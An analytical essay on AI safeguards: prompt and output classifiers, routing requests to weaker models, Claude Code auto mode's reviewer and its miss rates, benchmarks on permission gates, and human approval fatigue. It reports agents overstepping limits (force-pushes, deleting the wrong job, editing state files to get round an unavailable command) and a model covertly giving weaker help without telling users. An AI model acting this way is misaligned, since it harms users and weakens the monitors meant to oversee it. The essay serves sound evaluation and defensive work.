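When a request is hard to judge, the answer may be easier to judge. A filter that sees only the question "What is suicide?" could flag it, but a dictionary definition is plainly harmless. A developer can let the model write its answer and then check it before the user sees it.

One cautious way to handle an uncertain prompt is to let the model answer, then check the response before releasing it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports a test of this approach using Jev, a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgement a developer specifies. Jev scored 970 prompts for harmfulness before they reached a small language model. In one set-up, prompts that scored below 0.3 were answered without further checks, and prompts that scored 0.9 or above got no answer.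 For the prompts in between, Jev also scored the finished response and blocked it if the score was 0.5 or more.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Prompts needing output review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | none |
| Block prompts at 0.5 or above | 2.4% | 10.8% | none |
| Block prompts at 0.9 or above | 6.5% | 1.6% | none |
| The same, and review answers to prompts from 0.3 to 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
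| Block prompts at 0.765 or above | 4.6% | 4.0% | none |

Jev checked answers to 36 harmful prompts and 43 safe ones. The review blocked seven of the answers to harmful prompts (19%) and six of the answers to safe ones (14%), so it barely distinguished between the two groups. The last row shows that a single, well-chosen threshold did better than the review at the same rate of false refusals.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari improved the review by adjusting all its thresholds together. On the same prompts, the adjusted version answered 3.9% of the harmful ones and refused 4.0% of the safe ones. But when they chose the thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the best version didn't use output review.

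Jev reviewed responses without the questions, which probably explains some of its mistakes, such as blocking an answer about how to stage a massacre for a television programme. A reviewer given both might do better. The study also counted any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, but of 40 such answers checked by hand, six were safe.

The trade-off looks worse if harmful prompts are rare. Suppose 100 prompts in 10,000 are harmful. At the rates in the table, adding the review would stop about one more harmful prompt and refuse about 240 more safe ones. Ordinary traffic would see fewer added refusals, since XSTest's safe prompts are chosen to be confusing and most real prompts would never reach the review. But the estimate is a reasonable warning for a service whose honest users often discuss violence, such as a site for crime writers.

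The other recent test, *Beyond the Prompt*, had a similar result. A classifier that checked the prompt didn't increase refusals on XSTest, while one that checked the response did. Combining the two scores under one threshold avoided most of that increase, with a refusal rate of 15.6% compared with 12.2% for the unprotected model. Output review can catch harmful detail that the prompt gave no sign of, but a developer should tune it together with the prompt classifier and confirm on new data that it helps.

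### Passing the request to a weaker model

A system can pass a doubtful request to a weaker model, which can still answer most questions but is less useful to someone who wants to cause serious harm. This reduces the harm that could result if the request is unsafe, but it doesn't determine whether the request is safe.

Suppose misuse does 1,000 units of harm with the strong model and 50 with the weaker one, while a refusal does 5 units of harm to an honest user and a weaker answer does 0.5. If the system can only use the strong model or refuse, refusing does less expected harm whenever the chance of misuse is above 0.5%. If it can also use the weaker model, it should do so when the chance is between about 0.05% and 8%, and refuse only above that, so many honest users get an adequate answer instead of none.

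Anthropic adopted this approach when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate classifiers check each request. If they flag one as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, it goes to an older model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and the system tells the user about the switch. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that they were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

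The 5% counts both correct and incorrect flags, so it is not an error rate. If the classifiers flag 400 sessions in 10,000 and 10 of the 10,000 involve misuse, at least 390 of the flagged sessions are harmless. The 5% is also an average, and the rate varies widely between users. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model, so a biologist might hardly have used Fable 5.

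Even a careful user can trigger a switch by accident. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. After a switch, the conversation stays with the older model until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. For companies that use Fable 5 through its programming interface, a flagged request gets no answer unless they have set up the switch themselves.

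Complaints soon followed. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the older model. When Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension, it added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

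The strongest objections were to a hidden restriction. Fable 5 originally gave users less effective help with some work on developing advanced language models without telling them. Researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic made the restriction visible within days and apologised for what it called "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

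Hiding a restriction causes practical as well as ethical problems, because it prevents the complaints that would normally reveal a wrongful block. A researcher who receives a deliberately weakened answer has no reason to complain, because it looks like the best the model can do. The researcher may also draw false conclusions from the answer.

Anthropic has since narrowed the visible safeguards. It rewrote the biology classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced switches on biology questions by about 85%. In cybersecurity, *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model's safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of that drop came from a policy change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them. Neither percentage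 measures how many harmful requests now get through, so it is hard to judge from them whether the new balance is better.

### When nobody can establish intent

Biology is the hardest case for all of these responses, because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic gave this overlap as its reason for blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months, which would have affected every user.

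Anthropic's biology classifier still blocks a band of requests that are very likely harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic also still blocks requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model isn't usable for professional drug development. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

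Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, but it doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company couldn't tell whether they did, and erred on the side of caution because missing a real threat could have severe consequences.

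| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, planned at a military institute | The classifier blocked the requests, and the platform that sent them began passing such requests to other companies' models |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Classifiers kept the work on two of Claude's weakest models, which gave limited help |
| How relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
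| A collection of venom toxins, for painkillers and other drugs | The classifier mostly let the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | The classifier mostly let the work through |

A clarifying question would have helped little in these cases. The last researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the toxin vague in progress reports. Others may not know what their own work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of its thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

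The bird flu case is the best evidence for relying on weaker models. But the smallpox case shows that the fallback model can soon be a strong one. Opus 5, which wrote the grant application, now answers the biology questions Fable 5 isn't allowed to. A developer who uses an older model as a fallback has to test how much help it gives, and repeat the test whenever a newer model replaces it. The chikungunya case also shows that a blocked user may go to a competitor.

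The classifier wasn't designed for the last two cases. Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these cases involved experts working on new compounds. The report concludes that in such areas a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it can't reliably identify what the user intends.

Anthropic was able to act anyway because the users had broken a clearer rule by disguising their location to use Claude from places where the company doesn't offer it. In the toxin cases, this was the stated reason for closing the accounts. A rule about where a request comes from is easier to enforce than one about the user's intent, but it also excludes honest scientists in the same countries. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian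 science. A CNN story carried by Scripps News described all 35 as potentially concerning, which shows how easily people can come under suspicion just because their work was reviewed.

Anthropic and OpenAI now prefer to check the user instead of the request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can apply for fuller access to the company's models through its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI considers the intended use and the institution's safety and security controls. These checks provide evidence that a single conversation can't, but they take time and favour people at established institutions.

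Verification also doesn't remove all the doubt. The bird flu researcher worked in a credible institutional setting, and the research could have helped detect a dangerous strain early. It could also have produced one, through malice or a laboratory accident. Even if an AI company knew exactly what the researcher intended, people would disagree about whether it should assist with such work, so the company would still need a policy.

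### Choosing a reversible action

An agent can often do a task in a way that someone can undo, whereas an assistant that answers a question can't take the answer back. The agent can save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. In the token example, it could request a new token that can read only one project and expires after an hour.

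Holding files for 30 days before deleting them is the one response that also helps with unfamiliar cases, because nobody has to predict what might go wrong as long as someone notices in time. If the agent moves a file that the accounts department uses every week, somebody will miss it and restore it. If the department needs the file only at the end of the year, 30 days is too short, and the agent has merely delayed the deletion. The holding period should therefore depend on how often people use the files.

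Undoing an action on a computer does not always undo its effects. An agent can put a configuration file back, but it can't recover the orders a shop lost while its website was down. A stolen token that expires after an hour still gives the thief an hour to copy the code. Before treating an action as reversible, an agent should consider who might rely on the file or see the secret in the meantime.

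## How automated checks on AI agents perform

Safeguards such as saving an email as a draft or issuing a short-lived token help only if something first identifies the actions that need them. In coding agents, a language model increasingly makes that judgment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, passes most of these decisions to an automated reviewer. It is a useful case because Anthropic has published its design and error rates, and outside researchers have tested it.

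### How auto mode decides

Each action falls into one of three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run at once. So does anything the user's settings always allow, except that auto mode suspends settings broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review them later through version control, which records every change.
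3. Everything else goes to a classifier. This includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, changes to files elsewhere and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the same model receives the same input again and reasons about it before giving a final verdict. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower second one is rarely needed.

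The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't use them to get an action approved. Tests also favoured this choice. When the explanations and results were included, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With the actions alone, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. However, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

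More than 20 rules describe what to block, such as irreversible deletion, skipping safety checks on shared systems and switching off logging. The classifier compares an action with these rules, then with a short list of exceptions, then considers whether the user authorised it. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

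When the system blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach without working around the restriction. A wrongful block therefore usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and hands over to a person. If the agent is running without a user interface, the system ends the process instead.

### What the second look gains and loses

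Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and missed harms on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

| Stage | Wrongful blocks | Missed harms, real | Missed harms, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check can only release actions that the filter flagged. Of those, it released about 95% of the benign actions, but also about 11% of the real dangerous ones.

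The miss rates for real dangerous actions are imprecise because the sample has only 52 actions. The 17% rate represents about nine misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%, and the increase from 6.6% to 17% comes from about five actions. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. If harmful actions that nobody noticed are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

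To see what the rates mean in use, suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous:

| Result | Filter alone | Filter and second look |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Benign actions blocked | about 8,500 | about 400 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

Even with the second look, five out of six blocks are wrong, because benign actions are much more common than dangerous ones. The second look avoids about 8,100 wrongful blocks but misses ten more harms, so it is worthwhile unless a missed harm is more than roughly 800 times as bad as a wrongful block. If 1,000 of the actions were dangerous, that threshold would be about 80 times.

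The second look is clearly worth having for routine work, where a wrongful block leads to one retry and most mistakes can be fixed. But deleting a customer database could easily be more than 800 times as bad as a retry, so for actions like that, a developer should let the filter's flag stand or refer the case to a person.

The handover limits also depend on these rates. If wrongful blocks were independent of one another, three given actions would all be wrongly blocked about once in 16 million times. Three blocks in a row therefore usually mean that the agent keeps trying for the same result or that the classifier keeps misreading the same task, and a person should check in either case. But the limit also gives an agent up to three tries at something dangerous. Suppose each try has a 17% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is then 17% if the classifier judges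 all three alike, and 43% (1 − 0.83³) if its verdicts are independent.

### Partial consent read as full consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user told an agent to "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then tried a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history, and the classifier accepted the request as consent. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as standing permission.

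A user can agree to a kind of action without agreeing to every target or to the largest possible effect. A request to "clean up old branches" permits deletion, but it leaves unclear whether that covers only the copies on the user's own machine or also the ones shared with colleagues. A conservative classifier would allow only what both readings permit, which is deleting the old branches on the user's machine.

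Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every rewording it tried outweighed the benefits. This is plausible because users leave most steps of a task unstated, so a classifier that required explicit consent for each step would block much of the work they wanted done.

### Categories that are never approved

In August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans began starting in auto mode, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several changes to the classifier. The most important is a category of hard denials, which the classifier is designed never to approve and which includes sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to do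 this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Because consent doesn't override a hard denial, partial consent can't cause a miss as long as the classifier recognises the action. However, some legitimate sharing takes an extra step.

According to Anthropic's documentation, an exception added by one developer can override an organisation's ordinary block rules. An administrator who wants a firm prohibition has to put it in a separate list of denied actions, which applies before the classifier evaluates the action. Such a list is more dependable than a model's judgement, but like any denylist, it doesn't block harmful actions that nobody thought to include.

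Other changes give the classifier information it used to lack. It now checks whether a code upload is going to a public, private or trusted destination, and it receives the state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work. In the token example, this is like looking up D (whether the material leaves the organisation) instead of inferring it from the command.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after such improvements, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On cases that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of the harms the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. These results are good evidence that the extra context helps, but they don't show that the 17% has fallen to 7%, because Apollo's cases were synthetic and deliberately difficult.

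Anthropic also reports that auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did, and that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. It presents the Gusto figure as evidence that the classifier is effective, but the figure alone doesn't show that the classifier stopped anything dangerous. With a wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

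### An independent test on ambiguous instructions

At launch, Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that some risky actions might get through if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts for routine maintenance, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service. The user's general aim is clear, but the prompts vary in how precisely they identify the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting is. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones (95% interval 74% to 87%).

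BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, gives the total counts. Together with the paper's percentages, they show where the misses occurred:

| Type of action | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Benign, blocked | Benign, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits in the project | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Actions the classifier checked | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
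| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Nearly half of the misses were file edits that never reached the classifier. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the file that recorded the system's state. The second-tier rule is based on the assumption that edits inside a project are low-risk, which was wrong in these cases. Anthropic's documentation lists protected locations where auto mode never approves edits automatically, but files elsewhere don't get this protection.

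The gap between 17% and 81% is too large to be chance, since the two intervals don't come close to overlapping. The unchecked edits explain only a small part of it, because the classifier still missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did check. The main reason is the choice of cases. Anthropic collected actions that people had noticed and objected to in ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues wrote every prompt to leave something unsettled, and the classifier's trouble with partial consent matters most in such cases. Ji and colleagues say the two results reflect different workloads and don't contradict each other.

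Neither figure applies to every organisation. If a quarter of a team's dangerous actions resembled those in AmPermBench and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate would be 33%. The test also predates the August changes, and its labels came from another Claude model with human checks, so some may be wrong.

The share of dangerous actions also varies. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by several of the same researchers, tested agents without any approval step. It used 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks, ranging from fully explicit ones to vague ones with phrases such as "the old one" in place of a name. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or more than they should have in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Agents changed the wrong object mainly because the target was vague. Hints that a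 mistake would affect other people or a live system barely made them less likely to act.

The share of a reviewer's blocks that are correct can also be misleading. In AmPermBench, 142 of the 253 actions were dangerous, and 55% of the blocks were correct. In the example with 100,000 actions, only 17% of the blocks were correct, although the classifier missed a much smaller share of the harms. A developer who judged reviewers by their share of correct blocks would prefer the worse performance in AmPermBench.

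### The same operation with a different permission

An automated reviewer can score well by learning that some operations are usually dangerous. Testing whether it responds to permission requires keeping the operation fixed and changing only the permission. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* with a benchmark called AuthorizationPairs, which places each of 50 operations in four situations, two where it is allowed and two where it is forbidden. For example, a refund is allowed while a manager's delegation is in force and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A reviewer that always allows or always blocks is wrong in half of the situations.

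Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, a guard model that reads a written policy, made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. The other six reviewers all made errors. Three allowed between six and 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and denied between eight and 15 of the 80 lawful ones, while Nemotron, a model from NVIDIA, allowed 58 of the forbidden ones. Some current models can therefore do this task, but a developer can't assume that a given reviewer will do it correctly.

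The study also found that a block doesn't always mean the reviewer made a decision. In one set-up, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B had to write a structured report, and the software counted any report it couldn't read as a block. All 80 forbidden operations were blocked, but 58 of those blocks came from unreadable reports and only 22 were real denials. Just ten of the 80 lawful operations ran. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, 71 lawful operations ran and still no forbidden ones, although up to six forbidden ones got through in repeated runs. Blocking after a failed review is a sensible default, but a developer should log failures separately to be able to distinguish a broken reviewer from a strict one.

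Adding a second reviewer is not always an improvement. Jing and colleagues used 1,215 requests with correct answers computed from formal access rules. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one forbidden request and correctly approved 757 of the 767 lawful ones. Requiring Safeguard's approval as well blocked the forbidden request but rejected another 171 lawful ones. On this mix of cases, the second reviewer is worthwhile only if approving a forbidden request is more than 171 times as bad as rejecting a lawful one.

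Auto mode blocks an action only if both the filter and the second check flag it, so the second check reduces wrongful blocks but adds missed harms. Jing and colleagues' arrangement runs an action only if both reviewers approve it, so adding a second reviewer has the opposite effect. The better arrangement depends on which error would be worse for the action in question.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, asked whether a safety-relevant fact affects what a model does as much as it affects the model's judgement. They wrote 300 pairs of situations that differ in a single fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. For judgements, they measured

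$$\Delta = P(\text{block} \mid \text{unsafe}) - P(\text{block} \mid \text{safe})$$

A model that always responds correctly scores 100 percentage points, while one that ignores the fact scores zero, however strict it is. For actions, the comparison was between how often the model took the proposed step in the safe version and how often it did so in the unsafe version.

| Model | Judging the step | Choosing to take it or stop | Choosing freely what to do next |
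|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73 | 68 | 42 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 71 | 46 | 40 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59 | 36 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 55 | 28 | 20 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 54 | 45 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53 | 41 | 11 |

All six models responded less to the fact when acting than when judging. GLM called 59% of the unsafe steps unsafe, but took 98% of them when free to choose. This is a good argument for a separate check that only judges, even if the same model does the checking. It is also a reason not to assume that an agent will act on its answers about safety.

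When judging, every model responded least to facts about scope and consent, scoring 31 to 47 points, compared with 84 to 95 for facts about explicit rules. Auto mode's most common mistake fits this pattern. The test itself may explain part of the difference, since two human checkers both accepted only 105 of 120 sampled pairs on every criterion.

Small models used as checks may block many of an agent's actions while barely distinguishing authorised instructions from unauthorised ones. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compared pairs of cases with the same action and instruction, where the instruction came from the user in one case and from text returned by a tool in the other. A three-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance, while a seven-billion-parameter judge did so 97% of the time. In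 a separate trial, a three-billion-parameter check blocked 78% of an agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

### The same command with a different consequence

Sometimes neither the command nor the conversation shows whether a command is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, which could be only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A reviewer that reads only the command receives the same text in both cases, so making the reviewer stricter blocks the harmless version as often as the harmful one.

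The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that destroys a file, and paired each with a safe version that used the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, the figures were 19.7% and 14.8%. These results are better evidence about auto mode's approach than about the product, because the classifier ran on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's model, and the agent also came from another company.

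Their alternative, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

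| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented harm, but the reviewer still wrongly blocked some safe counterparts of harmful commands. Observing the effects instead removed nearly all of these wrongful blocks and added only about half a second to each allowed command. When a fact is missing, then, obtaining it is much better than adjusting a threshold.

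A trial run is limited because the program may behave differently the next time and, with the network off, the run can't show what would have happened outside. Wu and colleagues also point out that harmless-looking commands could add up to a harmful change. In the token example, a trial run would show that the command reads a secret and tries to contact the cluster, but not whether the engineer had agreed to it.

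### From harmful text to harmful actions

Many developers already have guard models that screen text for violence, hate or dangerous instructions, but the evidence suggests that these models transfer only partly to agents. An unauthorised refund, for example, involves no offensive wording. In AuthorizationPairs, Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, even though the researchers counted its "controversial" verdicts as blocks. It blocked nothing in Wu and colleagues' tests with hidden harm.

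Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, show where the transfer succeeds and where it fails. They tested three content guards on two sets of agent actions. In one, the danger usually begins with a harmful request from the user. In the other, the user's request is ordinary but the agent's action departs from it. The scores are F1, out of 100:

| Guard model | Harmful requests | Ordinary requests, unsafe actions | Complete records of agents' work |
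|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 77 | 0 | 19 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82 | 26 | 16 |
| ProGuard | 82 | 10 | 33 |
| StepGuard, trained on agent actions | 75 | 93 | 83 |

Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe actions in the middle column, but its accuracy there was still about 71% because most of the actions were safe. A developer who looked only at accuracy could wrongly conclude that it works. The content guards did slightly better than StepGuard on harmful requests, so a system that faces both problems may need both kinds of guard.

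StepGuard's training data helps explain its advantage. Zheng and colleagues generated records that are identical up to a risky step and then continue either safely or unsafely, along with harmless tasks that use the same tools. This keeps the model from learning to treat a particular tool as a sign of danger.

Content guards don't even perform reliably across different kinds of text. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards in eight fields. Llama Guard 3 scored 82 on cybersecurity but only 14 on code generation. The guards were generally more likely to miss harmful text than to flag harmless text, which makes them poorly suited to reviewing actions that can't be undone.

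An agent can also produce safer text than another while taking less safe actions. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that GPT-5.3 produced less unsafe text than GPT-5.2 (9.4% compared with 17.0%) but made more unsafe tool calls (16.8% compared with 8.0%). The usual advice to check each action beforehand did not hold for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made the fewest unsafe calls (2.4%) when the guard checked only its text, compared with 6.8% when the guard checked each action beforehand. A developer should therefore test a guard with the agent it will review, and repeat the test when either changes.

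## What human review adds and where it fails

Many safeguards for AI agents end by handing the decision to a person, as auto mode does after repeated blocks. This helps only if the person decides better than the system would have. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of whether people do.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only the text had changed, so approving the command had no effect.

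The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
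| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If they had been able to overrule its blocks and had answered in the same way, the share would have fallen to 13%.

They might not have, because the dangerous command appeared among routine ones with nothing to mark it as doubtful, whereas a reviewer who receives a referral knows that something may be wrong. The 13.6% is therefore good evidence about ordinary permission prompts but weak evidence about referral. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a tester who rejected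 everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and reported the results in an article announcing that the product would become the default.

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the users had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

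These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm was overall. For example, if the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the flagged harms would have been 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have had the higher rate. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but adds little to it.

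### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. This suggests that many users have stopped reading the prompts, although the high approval rate could be correct if nearly all the commands are safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A system that treats past approvals as a preference may therefore learn to allow actions that the user approved only because they were tired.

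Even developers who review code carefully often approve some of an agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than the others, so warning people may not be enough.

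Human review fails partly because real danger is rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other items about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. There was no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

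These experiments used visual searches, so the size of the effect may differ for shell commands. But the same mechanism would explain why the testers got worse, because with each harmless prompt they had more reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

Referral can help by raising the share of dangerous cases that a reviewer sees. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 agent actions was dangerous, compared with one in six of the actions that auto mode blocked. Someone who reviews only the blocked actions sees dangerous ones often enough to keep looking for them.

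Anthropic's figures on plans also suggest that people pay more attention to rare, substantial questions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users must have rejected plans because they preferred a different approach, so the rejections are better evidence of attention than of skill at spotting danger. Some agents already ask users to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This reduces the number of questions, but a user reviewing the plan wouldn't have caught the token upload unless the agent had included it.

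Another remedy is to mix in test cases whose answers are known. Many countries require airport screening systems to project fictitious weapons into images of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a similar method with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Mixing 50 searches that always contained a T into 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary searches. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the test cases contained it. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

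A developer could test reviewers by inserting dangerous-looking commands that never run. This would measure what share of known harms each reviewer catches, but it would probably help little with unfamiliar harms.

### How good a reviewer has to be

The earlier rule for choosing among allowing, blocking and referral assumed a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that reviewers catch a share *s* of unsafe actions and never reject safe ones. Referral then costs

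$$r + p(1-s)M$$

on average, because the reviewer approves some of the harms. It has the lowest expected cost only when

$$\frac{r}{sM} < p < \frac{B-r}{(1-s)M+B}$$

With *M* = 100, *B* = 2 and *r* = 1 as before, the range shrinks quickly as reviewers miss more:

| Share of harms caught | Refer when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% and 50% |
| 99% | 1.0% and 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% and 8.3% |
| 75% | 1.3% and 3.7% |
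| 13.6% | never |

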